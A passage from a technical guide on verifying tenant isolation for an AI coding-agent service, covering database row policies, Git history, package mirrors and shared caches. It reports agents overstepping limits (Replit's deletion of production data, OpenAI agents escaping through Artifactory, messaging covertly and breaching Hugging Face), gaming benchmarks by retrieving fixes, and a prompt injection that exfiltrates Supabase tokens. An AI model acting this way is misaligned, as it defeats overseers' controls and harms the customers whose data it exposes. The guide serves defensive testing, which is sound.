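The last case is easy to miss in a review because the policies still appear in the schema. Adding a policy can also weaken the protection. By default, Postgres shows a row if any applicable policy allows it. A broad policy added for a monthly report can therefore expose rows that a stricter policy would hide, unless the broad policy applies only to the reporting role. However, a row must satisfy every applicable policy marked "restrictive".

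### Roles and views that escape the row rules

Superusers, the roles with full control of the server, always bypass row-level security, as do roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute. A table's owner also bypasses it unless the owner turns on the FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY option. The owner's exemption is the one most likely to cause problems for a small service, where a single account often creates the tables and then runs the application's queries, so even correct policies may have no effect on the application.

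Views can expose hidden rows even to a role that is not exempt from row policies. A view is a saved query that users can read like a table. By default, PostgreSQL applies the row policies of the view's owner, so a view owned by a superuser can return everybody's rows to an ordinary user. Burwell's *How to Add Row Level Security to Views in PostgreSQL* shows a customer querying such a view and seeing the other customers' data, although the policy on the underlying table is working. Current versions of PostgreSQL have a view option, security_invoker, that applies the caller's permissions and policies instead.

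CYBERTEC's *View permissions and row-level security in PostgreSQL* explains that Postgres checks permission to use a function inside a view against the user querying the view, not the view's owner. But a function marked SECURITY DEFINER runs with its owner's rights and can return data that the caller couldn't read directly. The probes must therefore cover every view and function that the query tool's role can use, as well as the tables.

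A test run under the wrong role can therefore produce a false failure or a false pass. According to Supabase, queries in its web dashboard run as postgres, an administrative role, so checking the policies there doesn't test the application's access. It is worse to test with a restricted role, see only one customer's rows and record a pass when the production tool connects as the table's owner.

The test must use the query tool's production role, preferably by sending requests through the tool itself. The tester can confirm the role by running `select current_user`, as Supabase (2026) recommends after changing the role behind its self-hosted SQL editor. If the tool accepts only fixed requests, an administrator can look up the role of the tool's connection in the server's list of active sessions.

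PostgreSQL's demonstration uses the command SET ROLE, which lets an administrator take on another role's permissions without logging in again. This is a quick way to check a policy, but it doesn't test the login or apply the role's default settings, so it can't replace a test through the query tool.

### Two customers, A and B

Suppose the tasks table has one canary row for customer A and another for customer B. Both rows also contain the ordinary word "invoice", so the stand-in process can search for them without knowing either canary. The search tool logs in as task_reader, a role that can read the tasks table and a summary view but owns neither. The table has this policy:

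```sql
ALTER TABLE tasks ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_tasks ON tasks
  USING (customer = current_setting('app.customer'));
```

Before each search, the tool sets `app.customer` to the customer whose task is running. It then runs a fixed query and relies on the policy to remove other customers' rows. The summary view has `security_invoker` turned on. The stand-in runs in A's workspace and tries the following probes.

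| Probe from A's workspace | Expected result | Result if the tool connects as table owner |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to the Postgres port | Denied | Denied |
| Find and use the local socket | Absent | Absent |
| Search all readable files for data files, backups and logs | Absent | Absent |
| Search tasks for "invoice" | A's canary only | Both canaries |
| Request B's task by its number | No row | B's canary |
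| Repeat the search, naming B as the customer | A's canary only, or a refusal | Both canaries |
| Search the summary view for "invoice" | A's canary only | Both canaries |

The first three results are the same in both columns, so a tester who checked only the direct routes would pass a service that returns every customer's tasks to anyone who searches for a common word.

Postgres drops filtered rows without an error, so if a search from A's workspace returns only A's canary, that shows the search works but not that B's row exists. As a control, the same search from B's workspace should return B's canary.

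If the tool connects as the table's owner, turning on FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY would correct the last column. Moving the tool to a role that owns nothing is safer, because an owner can turn row-level security off again. The view still needs its own check after that change. If somebody recreates it without security_invoker and an exempt role owns it, the last probe will return both canaries while the other searches still pass.

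The probe that names B tests where the tool gets the customer's identity. Draxlr's *MCP Servers for SQL*, a vendor's guide to the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting language models to tools and data), advises taking that identity from the authenticated session and never from an argument that the model fills in. Otherwise the agent process could choose whose data to read, and the policy would enforce that choice even if it was wrong.

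The same guide recommends setting the customer inside the transaction that runs the query, using SET LOCAL, which lasts only for that transaction. This matters when tasks share a pool of database connections. Replit, a platform on which an AI agent builds and runs apps, explains in its documentation that session settings don't work reliably on its pooled connections because successive transactions can run on different server connections. In the example service, a setting left over from B's search could apply to A's next search. A single search is unlikely to reveal this fault, so the tester should run many searches from both workspaces at the same time. A search with no customer set should fail or return nothing.

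Tools that accept arbitrary SQL need a stricter design. The policy above relies on `app.customer`, and a caller who can write the whole query may be able to change that setting. Similarly, if the tool logs in with a powerful role and then switches to a weaker one, the caller may be able to switch back. For such a tool, each customer should have a separate database login with no right to any other customer's rows. The tester can then let the stand-in run any SQL and check all the query results.

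Checks that keep data consistent, such as a rule that every project name must be unique, bypass row-level security and can leak information without returning a row. If A's agent can create projects and Postgres rejects a name as already taken, A learns that some other customer has a project with that name. The PostgreSQL documentation warns about covert channels of this kind. No canary would appear in the output, so the tester has to look for these leaks in the schema. In the example service, requiring project names to be unique only within each customer would remove this leak.

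Timing can also defeat a policy. The PostgreSQL documentation describes a policy that looks up each user's clearance in a second table. An administrator lowers Mallory's clearance and, in the same transaction, writes a new secret into a row she could previously read. If Mallory requests that row with a lock at that moment, Postgres can check her old clearance and show her the new text. Ordinary probes would almost never hit this moment. Policies that use only values in the row itself, like the one above, avoid the problem, and the documentation recommends them where possible.

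### The Supabase case: a query tool with too many rights

In 2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated how a query tool's excess rights could expose private data (Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*). In the demonstration, a developer uses the coding agent Cursor, connected to a Supabase database through MCP, to list the latest support tickets. One ticket, written by an attacker, contains instructions for the agent. The agent follows them, reads a private table of access tokens and copies its contents into the ticket, where the attacker can see them.

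The agent acted as a confused deputy for the customer who wrote the ticket. Pomerium, a security vendor, describes what each party could access. The customer could only create a ticket and messages. The human support worker could read and answer tickets but had no right to the sensitive tables. The developer's agent connected with a key for service_role, which Supabase provides specifically to bypass row-level security. This let the agent read everything, so the attacker only needed to get text in front of it.

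Supabase disputed part of this account in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). It reported no known case of a customer losing data this way and said that row-level security remained "fully enforced", but acknowledged that the tool ran with higher privileges. Both descriptions of the row rules are accurate, because Postgres was enforcing its rules and those rules exempt the role that the agent used. The exemption matters most to a tester because it left the private table readable.

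Supabase had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow instructions inside them, tested the warnings on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not remove it, and Supabase concluded that "guardrails alone aren't enough".

Supabase had also introduced a read-only mode, a way to limit the tool to one project, and controls over which groups of tools the model can use. It currently advises developers not to connect the tool to production data or give it to their customers, because the tool acts with the developer's permissions. For anyone who must use real data, Supabase recommends read-only mode, which runs queries as a read-only Postgres user, but this mode is still optional. Supabase notes in the tool's code repository that the tool can reach every project in the account if the developer doesn't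 select one. The repository also lists a separate server that lets a company connect its own users to its app. Supabase had planned that server as a way to use an app's existing permissions and row policies.

Willison notes that read-only mode would have stopped the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket, but still considers read-only database access an enormous risk. In the example service, stolen data could still leak through the results sent to the customer. Supabase's tool can also fetch the server's logs by default, and read-only mode doesn't disable this function. Testing only the query function would therefore miss part of what the agent can read.

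The better remedy is to remove the query tool's extra rights. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a query tool that runs each statement with the privileges of the logged-in database user. If each customer has a separate login, an attacker who persuades the agent to ask for another customer's data gets nothing. The original problem returns if all tasks share one service account with broad rights.

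To test for this fault, the stand-in sends the request a deceived agent would send, and the checker searches the answer for canaries from tables the task is not authorized to read.

### The Replit case: production data in a development session

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted records from a customer's live database while working on an app. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. NDTV quotes Replit's chief executive confirming that an agent "in development" had deleted production data. SaaStr, the affected customer, says that the preview and live versions of the app used the same database, which its team had not expected. The agent's access matters for isolation because an agent that can delete rows from a live database can usually read them too.

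Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones. According to Fortune, the company also improved its tools for restoring data and began work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without allowing it to change anything.

The separation prevents the agent from changing production data, but not from reading it. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read production data for most apps through a read replica, a copy that Replit keeps up to date. This access is reasonable because the agent works for the app's owner and may need live data to find a fault. But the owner's database can hold other people's records, which an agent with read access can disclose. The same arrangement would fail the test in the example service, even though it would prevent the deletion from being repeated.

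Replit's set-up also shows how a probe can reach the wrong database. The variable DATABASE_URL holds one address in the development workspace and another in the published app, so a tester who followed it in the workspace would reach the development database and learn nothing about production. Another variable in Replit's shell can have the value "production" even while the workspace is using the development database, because it describes Replit's platform and not the user's app. Testers can tell which database a probe reached by putting a different canary in each.

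Copied settings caused a related problem on Replit's older system. When a user copied an app, the copy received the original's database address, so both apps used the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases in June 2026. A service that creates workspaces from templates should check for the same fault by starting two new workspaces and confirming that neither can read the other's canary.

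### Conditions for release

Before the example service goes into production, its tests must show that the agent process can't connect directly to the database, can't read any copy of it, and can't use a permitted tool to get information beyond the task's rights. Testing the last condition requires a written list of those rights. For the search tool, A's task may receive only the rows of the tasks table that belong to A. Every other table that contains customer data should have a canary for B, including tables the tool isn't supposed to use, because a forgotten grant or view could expose any of them.

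These results apply only to the schema and roles tested. A new table starts without row-level security, so if the query tool's role has access to new tables by default, a routine update that adds a table can expose every customer's rows in it. The tests should run again after each change to tables, views, functions or roles.

The roles in the test copy also have to match those in production. Replit's publishing process, for example, carries tables and row policies from development to production, but not grants or functions, and has only limited support for roles. A grant that protects a column in the test copy may therefore be different in the live database. The tester can compare the grants, role attributes and owners in the two databases without reading any customer's data.

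## Trusted mirrors of code and packages

The example service can keep agents away from Postgres entirely, but every task needs something from the mirrors. The harness copies part of the repository mirror into each workspace, so a tester has to check what that copy contains. The package mirror is a program that answers requests while the task runs, often with its own network connection and login, so the tester also has to check what the agent process can get it to do.

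### How Git keeps deleted history

Git, the standard version-control system, stores a project as a collection of objects. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes a commit as an object that records a snapshot of all the files, a message, and links to the commits before it. A reference is a named pointer to a commit, such as a branch or a tag. An object is reachable if a chain of links leads to it from a reference. Git also keeps reflogs, which record where each reference pointed in the past.

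Deleting a branch or resetting a repository to an older commit changes only the references. The later commits stay in the object store until Git's cleanup removes them, and by default it keeps recent objects and anything a reflog still refers to. An agent process that can read the store can list these objects without knowing a branch name.

This gives an exact condition for a workspace. Let b be the commit at which the task starts and H(b) the set of objects reachable from b. Let O(w) be the set of all objects that the agent process in workspace w can read, including any that its repository borrows from another one. The workspace exposes no history beyond the task's own if

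O(w) ⊆ H(b)

Any object in O(w) but outside H(b) comes from a later commit, another branch or another project. The condition does not cover secrets inside H(b), such as the deleted passwords mentioned earlier. Excluding those requires a copy without history.

### Four ways to make a workspace

| Method | What it does | History it leaves readable |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | Copies the whole repository | All branches and tags with their commits; copying the folder itself also brings reflogs and unreachable objects |
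| Shallow copy | Copies only the last few commits of a branch | Those commits, including any made after the task's starting point |
| Shared object store | Creates a new repository that refers to another one's objects | Every object in the other repository |
| Linked worktree | Attaches a second working folder to an existing repository | All of that repository's objects, branches and reflogs |

A shallow copy can fail without an obvious sign, even though it looks safest. When Git copies from an ordinary folder path on the same machine, it ignores the requested depth and gives only a warning. A harness that runs next to its mirror could therefore make full copies for months. Even a correct shallow copy records where it came from, so an agent process that can still reach the mirror can fetch the rest of the history.

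A linked worktree exposes the most because the agent process usually needs write access to the shared repository to commit. With that access, it could change other tasks' branches or the hooks that run on Git actions.

Devaipod runs a coding agent in a container beside a developer's own workspace and uses a shared object store. According to devaipod's *Agent Workspace Isolation*, this creates the agent's copy almost instantly and uses little disk space. The sharing requires the agent's container to mount the developer's workspace read-only. The documentation states that the agent cannot modify the developer's files, but it does not rule out reading them. Read access is acceptable when one person owns everything in the workspace. In the example service, the same design with one store for all customers would let any task read every customer's code.

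Docker's sandboxes have a "clone mode", in which the agent works on a private copy of the repository inside a microVM. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that this protects the original repository "from modification, not from inspection". The sandbox mounts the original read-only, including files that Git does not track, so the agent can read a password file that the developer kept out of the repository. Docker also states that the repository's Git settings stay on the host. The agent's copy has its own configuration, but the mount covers the whole original folder, so a tester should also put a canary in the original configuration file.

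A harness can avoid these problems by preparing the copy outside the sandbox and attaching only the result. Superconductor, a company that runs coding agents, keeps the history that leads up to the starting commit, so agents can still see when and why a line changed. It removes all other references, clears the reflogs and deletes unreachable objects. The coding-tool company Cursor goes further in its benchmark runs. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor deletes the history, starts a new repository with a single commit, and restores the original only for grading. This also removes old passwords, but the agent loses information that a programmer would normally have.

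For the example service, keeping the earlier history is a reasonable default because that history belongs to the customer who ordered the task. Customers who know their history contains secrets should be able to choose the single commit instead.

### The SWE-bench exposure

The maintainers of SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark, made this mistake. SWE-bench gives an agent a real bug from an open-source project, with the code as it stood before the fix, and grades the result with hidden tests. In 2025, users discovered that agents could read later commits, tags and reflogs in the benchmark's environments that contained the reference fix, as Gui recounts. The maintainers had written a step to remove this history and believed that it worked.

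They estimated that only a tiny fraction of runs had used the leak, all with recent models, but they had searched only quickly and had no automatic way to check old runs. Later measurements on related benchmarks found much more copying. Jain had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The auditor judged that the model had searched the local history for the fix in 9 per cent of attempts and had looked it up on the public web in 57 per cent. Among successful attempts, 63 per cent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

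Cursor then reran the benchmark with a single-commit history and restricted internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Because Cursor applied both restrictions at once, the results do not show how much of each drop came from limiting the history. The auditor's figures suggest that web access mattered more.

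The maintainers repaired SWE-bench by removing future history from its environment images, and did further cleanup in early 2026. Cursor's stored copies predated the repair and still had the fault. A service that keeps its own mirror of images or repositories has the same problem, because a correction at the source does not reach earlier copies.

Removing later commits from a repository's history can also lead agents to look for the fix elsewhere. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents, reports that after its developers removed these commits from one set of tasks, 24 of 66 audited sessions fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes the same behavior on SWE-bench Verified.

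Gui removed later Git history and blocked the network, then gave nine models 20 hard tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, with three runs each. Nearly every model still looked for the answer. Some examined Git's internal storage, and others searched the whole file system for a newer copy of the source. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one of the eight models in his main comparison made such an attempt.

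The ninth model was Opus 4.8, and Gui recorded only a package query from it, which he considers ordinary engineering. He concludes that recent Claude models no longer behave this way, which is hard to reconcile with Jain's figures for the same model. However, Gui's models could only read and plan, while Jain's could use the web, and Jain notes that the prompt's wording changes how often models try this. One model's good behavior in one setup is therefore a poor reason to leave later commits in a workspace.

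The answer may also be outside the Git history. *Maco-RL* (2026), another paper on training agents, found models copying solutions from build folders, parallel source folders and existing copies of the code. Its developers removed all of these, along with installed copies of the target projects. *Avalon-M1* describes a set of tasks in which the environment introduced each bug as an uncommitted change, so the working version could be restored with Git. A package mirror can also supply the answer, even after the history has been cleaned. For example, if the task is to repair version 2.1 of a library, the mirror may offer version 2.2 with the fix.

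### What each permitted service adds to an agent's reach

An agent's reach, as defined earlier, includes A(t, p), whatever a trusted program t will fetch or do at the request of the agent process p. For a package mirror, this ought to be a list of packages. In practice it can include much more:

- Many package mirrors fetch a missing package from a public registry on demand, so a request from the sandbox causes a connection to the internet.
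- The mirror may log in to private registries and return packages that the agent process has no right to see.
- A mirror that caches packages on demand changes its contents whenever somebody downloads a new one. If other tasks can see the cache, every download can carry a message.
- The mirror has defects, like any large program.

A defect can remove the limit on what the mirror will do. If the agent process takes control of t, then A(t, p) grows to R(t), everything that t itself can reach. The worst case for a set of permitted services is therefore

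R(p) = D(p) ∪ R(t₁) ∪ R(t₂) ∪ …

where D(p) is again what the agent process can access directly. A firewall rule that blocks the sandbox from the internet gives little protection in this case if the package mirror next to it has an open connection. Lampson's rule of transitivity, that a program called by a confined program must be confined too, leads to the same conclusion.

The formula overstates the danger of a well-made service, which may be very difficult to take over. It is still the right basis for a design because an operator can list a service's connections and credentials and remove most of them, while nobody can list its undiscovered defects.

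### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 escape through a package cache, mentioned earlier, ended with OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research also studied it for six days on OpenAI's premises. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR's counts are estimates because the records were so large that it relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and it says those agents were often unreliable.

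The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, without direct internet access. The agents could install software from an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's commercial package repository.

The first signs of trouble came in May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory. They did not need to exploit a flaw, because OpenAI had given many workloads the same login, which allowed them to write files. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet through the service. In late June, other agents gained administrator rights over it. A monitoring alert on 27 June led OpenAI's staff to the message exchange, but the on-call responders advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

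On 5 July, after the agents' activity made Artifactory unavailable, OpenAI found the compromise and took the service offline. It removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the requests agents could make. A rebuilt Artifactory came online early on 6 July, and evaluations resumed the next day.

This repair lasted less than two days. The agents used flaws in the package service to make it send requests their own containers could not send. OpenAI had closed the known flaws, but the rebuilt service could still connect to the outside, and agents soon found another way to use that connection. Shortly after the rebuild, three attempts to reach outside addresses had failed, so a tester who repeated only the earlier requests might have recorded a pass.

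Agents also began exchanging messages again, this time without the shared login. METR explains that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate, and that permission to install packages was enough to leave messages in its cache. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents reached production systems and downloaded private code.

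The exchange made the agents more capable as well as more numerous. METR found that they reached milestones none could have reached alone, partly because some risked their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the rest. If the package service connects a thousand agents, an estimate based on one agent in one sandbox understates what they can do.

Starting on 9 July, an agent worked to place its own container image in the cache of Artifactory, the trusted mirror, under the name of a trusted image, and succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the image. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the cache and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from this research environment completely.

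The setting was unusual because the models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and the evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In a later test, OpenAI's production instructions and harness reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure, possibly by a factor of more than 100, so an ordinary coding service should see far fewer of them. But such a service may well also have a shared package service with an outside connection, and a single customer's malicious file could lead an agent to attack it, as an impossible task did here.

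### Static sets, one-way mirrors and filtered proxies

The safest replacement is a static package set. Someone chooses the packages in advance and attaches them to every sandbox as a read-only folder. The agent process cannot use the folder to fetch anything, because no service answers requests, and it cannot leave messages there, because it cannot write to the folder.

The drawback is that the agent can't use packages missing from the set. Customers' projects need thousands of packages in particular versions, and somebody has to add security updates. Missing packages can also affect the agent's behaviour. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings more often when expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. A task that needs an unavailable package should therefore stop with a clear error instead of leaving the agent to search for a substitute.

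A mirror with one-way updates covers more projects. A separate program, the updater, downloads packages from public registries and delivers them to the mirror. The mirror serves the sandboxes but has no outside connection and cannot send requests to the updater. If an agent process takes control of the mirror, it gains access to the packages but has no route to the internet.

This arrangement costs more to run because the operator must maintain two systems and the mirror must store packages before anybody requests them. New releases are unavailable until the next update. The updater also handles untrusted files, so it needs its own sandbox. The mirror's logs, listings and upload functions could still carry messages between tasks unless the operator removes them or gives each task a separate instance of the mirror.

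Of the three designs, a filtered proxy takes the least work to maintain. It forwards requests to approved registries, so packages are always current and nobody has to store them. Jain describes one that allows only a list of package registries, and calls it a "best-effort control". The proxy keeps the live outside connection that the other two designs remove. A list of approved addresses also does not separate downloads from uploads, and even the name of a requested package can carry data out.

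OpenAI's experience shows the first of these weaknesses. Besides Artifactory, its research environment had a web cache that gave some workloads internet access under central controls. In May, agents used this cache and login tokens that other people had accidentally exposed to create a repository on Hugging Face. Checking the destination was not enough, as with Claude Cowork's network filter, so a filter also has to restrict the type of request and the account.

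| Remedy | Can a request cause an outside connection? | Can tasks exchange messages through it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static read-only set | No | No | Missing and outdated packages |
| Mirror with one-way updates | No | Possibly, through whatever the service records | Storage, delay and a second system |
| Filtered proxy | Yes, by design | Possibly, through the cache or an outside site | A permanent outside connection to guard |

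For the example service, a one-way mirror of public packages is probably the best compromise. Each customer's private packages should be in a separate store that only that customer's tasks can access. The harness can prepare a static set of packages for any task whose result will be used as evidence of an agent's ability, since a static set also lets the harness leave out newer versions of the project under repair.

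### Testing what the copies contain

In the test copy of the service, the tester plants canaries in the places that a workspace for customer A should not include.

| Canary | Probe from A's workspace | Control run |
|---|---|---|
| File on a hidden branch | Unpack and return every readable Git object | Same probe in a full copy |
| Message and file of a later commit | Same probe | Same probe in a full copy |
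| Commit whose branch the tester has deleted | Same probe | Same probe in a copy of the mirror's folder |
| Customer B's private package | Search the mirror's listings and request the package by name | Same request from B's workspace |

Git compresses its objects, so the probe has to unpack them. A plain text search of the disk would miss a canary inside a compressed commit, and the tester would wrongly record it as absent. Package archives usually need unpacking for the same reason.

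Canaries show only whether the planted items leak. To check everything else, the tester can compare the two sets in the condition above. A trusted program lists the objects reachable from the task's starting commit, and the stand-in process lists all the objects it can read. Any object only on the second list is a leak. This comparison must run before the agent's first commit, which would add legitimate new objects.

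The stand-in should also look for the mirror at the location that the copy records as its source. In one of Gui's runs, a model suspected that this location might hold the missing commits and checked it. The folder no longer existed, but it might still exist in a service that keeps its mirror on the same host.

### Testing whether the mirror fetches for the agent

To test for onward connections, the tester sets up a recording server outside the service, at an address that no filter permits. The stand-in then tries to make the package mirror contact that server through each function the mirror offers. The tester judges the result from the server's log rather than the mirror's reply, because the mirror may make the connection and still return an error.

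Each attempt should use a new random name under a domain that the tester controls. If the mirror looks up the name, the lookup appears in the domain's DNS log even if a firewall blocks the connection, and the name identifies which function caused it. The tester also needs a second recording server on the internal network, because the mirror may be able to reach systems that the sandbox cannot, such as the database. For the control run, the tester gives the mirror an open connection and confirms that the same requests appear in the log.

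OpenAI's agents found flaws that JFrog did not know about, so a stronger test assumes that an agent has already taken over the mirror. The tester runs the stand-in in place of the mirror, with the mirror's account, network and credentials, and has it try to reach the internet, the database and every customer's private packages. This measures R(t) directly. If the stand-in cannot get out from there, a flaw in the mirror alone will not give an agent process a way out. The test will always find an outside connection if the mirror is a filtered proxy, so the tester should record which destinations and types of request the proxy allows.

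### Testing what the harness later trusts

Git hooks are easy to miss in a review because they do not appear in Git's normal list of changes. Besides hooks, an agent process can change other files that later run with more rights than it had. Docker also lists build files, editor settings and automated test configurations in a shared workspace. The mirror poses the same risk if the harness installs packages or starts images from it.

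The tester first records a hash of every package, image and repository branch that the harness relies on. The stand-in then tries to replace each one, upload a new version under the same name, and write to the mirror's copy of the code. Afterwards, the harness requests every item by name, as it normally would, and a trusted program compares the hashes. Requesting items by name is essential because in the OpenAI case the trusted image was intact at its original source and only the cache returned something else. In the control run, the tester makes one item writable and confirms that the comparison detects the change.

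As a simple precaution, the harness can request packages and images by hash, so that a substituted file fails the check even if the mirror serves it under the right name. The list of correct hashes must be stored where the agent process cannot write to it.

Test results need the same protection. *Avalon-M1* mentions a test runner that read its score from a file the agent could create. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for long programming tasks, builds and runs the agent's code under an account that cannot write the score file or read the expected outputs. It stops the agent's processes before computing the score. If the build fails or fewer tests run than expected, the score is zero, so an agent gains nothing by preventing the tests from running.

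In the same session, the tester can check whether tasks can exchange messages through the mirror. One stand-in downloads, uploads and requests items with a random marker in their names. Another, started as a different customer's task, lists everything visible to it in the mirror. If the marker appears in that list, the two tasks can communicate through the package service, even if neither can open the other's workspace.

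## Other workspaces: files, shared services and leftovers

Tasks in the example service share many things besides the package mirror. Customer A's task and customer B's task run on the same processor and disk, under the same harness, and perhaps with the same folder for temporary files. When B's task ends, a third customer's task may run in the same sandbox. Tests of the boundary between workspaces therefore have to cover both tasks that run at the same time and tasks that run one after the other.

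### What separates two tasks on one host

User accounts are the oldest form of separation on Linux, but they don't separate the 20 agent processes from each other if the harness runs them all under the same account. Each process can then open the others' files and usually read their environment variables.

Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of part of the system. With a mount namespace, A's task has its own tree of folders, and A has no path to B's folder unless someone mounted it in that tree. A process namespace hides other tasks' processes. A network namespace gives a task its own addresses and ports, so A can't connect to a test server that B starts on its local address. Each namespace isolates only its own part of the system, so two tasks with separate networks can still connect through a local socket in a folder they share.

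A container normally has all three namespaces but uses the host's kernel and may not have its own account. Two containers often run under the same account number, so if the operator attaches one folder to both, file permissions won't keep A out of B's files there.

A microVM adds a separate kernel. Docker Sandboxes runs each coding agent in its own microVM, and Docker states that the host and other sandboxes can't see a sandbox's processes. Because Docker relies on the microVM boundary for isolation, it lets the agent use administrator rights inside. User accounts within the microVM therefore can't protect one customer from another, so each customer needs a separate microVM, and the stand-in process should use administrator rights for its probes.

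| Separation | What it keeps from A | What can still connect A and B |
|---|---|---|
| User accounts | B's files and processes, if permissions are strict | Files that any account may read |
| Mount namespaces | Folders attached only to B | Folders attached to both |
| Process namespaces | B's processes and their variables | Files, sockets and the network |
| Network namespaces | Servers on B's local address | Sockets in a shared folder, routes through the host |
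| Separate kernels | B's data, even if A exploits a flaw in its own kernel | Shared folders, host services and hardware |

### The documented boundary of Docker Sandboxes

Docker's documentation describes its sandboxes more exactly than its blog post *Why MicroVMs*, which says the product has "no path back to the host". Sandboxes can't connect to one another directly over the network, and each has its own Docker daemon, image cache and installed packages. But Docker also lists several deliberate openings, three of which can connect one workspace to another.

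The workspace folder is the most obvious gap in isolation. In direct mode, the agent edits the developer's own files, so two sandboxes given the same folder share everything in it. Docker doesn't follow symbolic links that lead out of the workspace, but hard links get past its access rules. A hard link is a second name for the same file, and the rules check the name rather than the file. If a file outside the workspace is hard-linked to a name inside it, the agent can read and change that file.

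Hard links are a particular risk for a service with many workspaces, because some package managers save disk space by linking one cached file into every project. If the harness prepares workspaces this way, an edit by A can also change the file for B. A trusted program on the host can find these files by listing the files in a workspace that have more than one hard link.

The skills store is a folder of instructions and scripts that several sandboxes share. A sandbox with write access can change a skill that an agent in another sandbox later follows, even if that second sandbox has only read access. Docker acknowledges that this puts the participating sandboxes "in the same trust boundary". Its documentation describes the store as read-only by default in one place and read-write by default in another. Docker also warns that changing the setting doesn't affect existing sandboxes, so two sandboxes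 on one machine can have different rights. A tester should have the stand-in try to write to the store instead of relying on either description.

Docker leaves users to judge local MCP tool servers, which run on the host with the host's permissions, and advises treating them as "trusted host integrations". If one of these servers starts a container, it uses the host's Docker daemon. The microVM therefore does not limit what A can obtain through such a server. For example, a file-search tool that can read the folder containing all the workspaces would return B's files to A, and only a probe through the tool would reveal this.

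Sharing skills and tools is convenient and mostly harmless when one developer owns every workspace on the machine. In the example service, the operator should turn off the shared skills store and run a separate tool server for each customer.

### Other common joins

Many programs put files in the host's temporary folder by default. Other accounts can usually list the file names there, and whether they can read a file depends on the permissions set by the program that created it. Every workspace should have its own temporary folder and shared-memory folder, which programs use in much the same way.

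Build caches store downloaded or compiled code so that later tasks can reuse it. If A can read B's entries, B's code leaks, and if A can also change them, B's next task may run code that A chose. GitLab's *GHSA-9cmh-xcqm-5hqr* (2026) describes a fault of this kind in the workflow platform n8n, in the component that runs users' JavaScript. All users' code shared one cache of modules, so a user could alter a cached module and affect other users' runs. According to the advisory, this was not a sandbox escape, so a test that looked only for escapes would have missed it. A safer cache has separate entries for each customer, or lets only a trusted builder write to it.

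A shared container daemon is worse because it controls every container. Docker's *Advanced configurations*, which covers an older version of the product, warns that an agent with access to the daemon's socket can start or stop any container and access stored volumes. Giving each sandbox its own daemon avoids this.

Cloud storage can expose one task's files to another even if the two never share a host. If the harness saves results in storage buckets named after task numbers, an agent process that knows its own number can guess the names of other buckets. Random names are harder to guess, but they can still appear in logs and links, so the storage service must also check who is making each request. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53536*, an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a failure of this check in Activepieces, an open-source workflow platform. The download function accepted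 any valid login token, even one issued for another purpose, and could return another customer's file.

Callers could not choose whose file they received, and the result varied as the database changed. A tester who asked once for B's file and received something else might have recorded a pass. So the checker should search for every customer's canary, and the stand-in should repeat the request while other tasks add files.

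A single setting can also determine whether users share a workspace. AgentScope, a framework for building agents, lets a developer keep a separate sandbox state for each session, user or agent, or one for everyone. The default is per session, but the per-agent setting gives all users of an agent the same workspace. A tester should check this setting in production as well as in the test copy.

Customers of a hosted service often can't run these tests themselves. The Hacker News (2026) describes a flaw called Rogue Agent in Google's Dialogflow CX, a platform for building conversational agents. Anyone with permission to edit an agent could run Python in a shared environment that customers had no way to inspect. Only the provider of such an environment can provide evidence that one customer's code is separate from another's.

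### The Activepieces cache flaw

A second flaw in Activepieces exposed customers' files directly. NVD's *CVE-2026-48499 Detail* (2026), published on 30 July in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a fault in the sandbox for users' code. Activepieces built a file path partly from user-supplied text that it didn't check properly, so a logged-in user who could write workflows could reach other customers' files on the same worker (the machine or process that runs the workflows). OSV's *CVE-2026-48499* (2026) identifies the shared component as the sandbox's cache.

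The exposed files held other customers' workflows and code, along with any data embedded in them. The user could also change the files, and the altered code would run the next time the victim's workflow ran. GitHub rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and Activepieces fixed it in version 0.84.0.

The write access made the flaw more serious than a leak of cached files. Code that A plants in B's workflow runs as B, so it can read whatever B's workflow can read, including things that were never in the cache. A test that only checked A's output for B's canaries would detect the leak but not the write access. To detect the write access, the tester has to let A attempt a harmless change and then run B's task again.

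### Covert channels: reading files and passing messages

Covert channels, Lampson's term for signals sent through things not meant to carry information, make it necessary to separate two claims about workspaces A and B:

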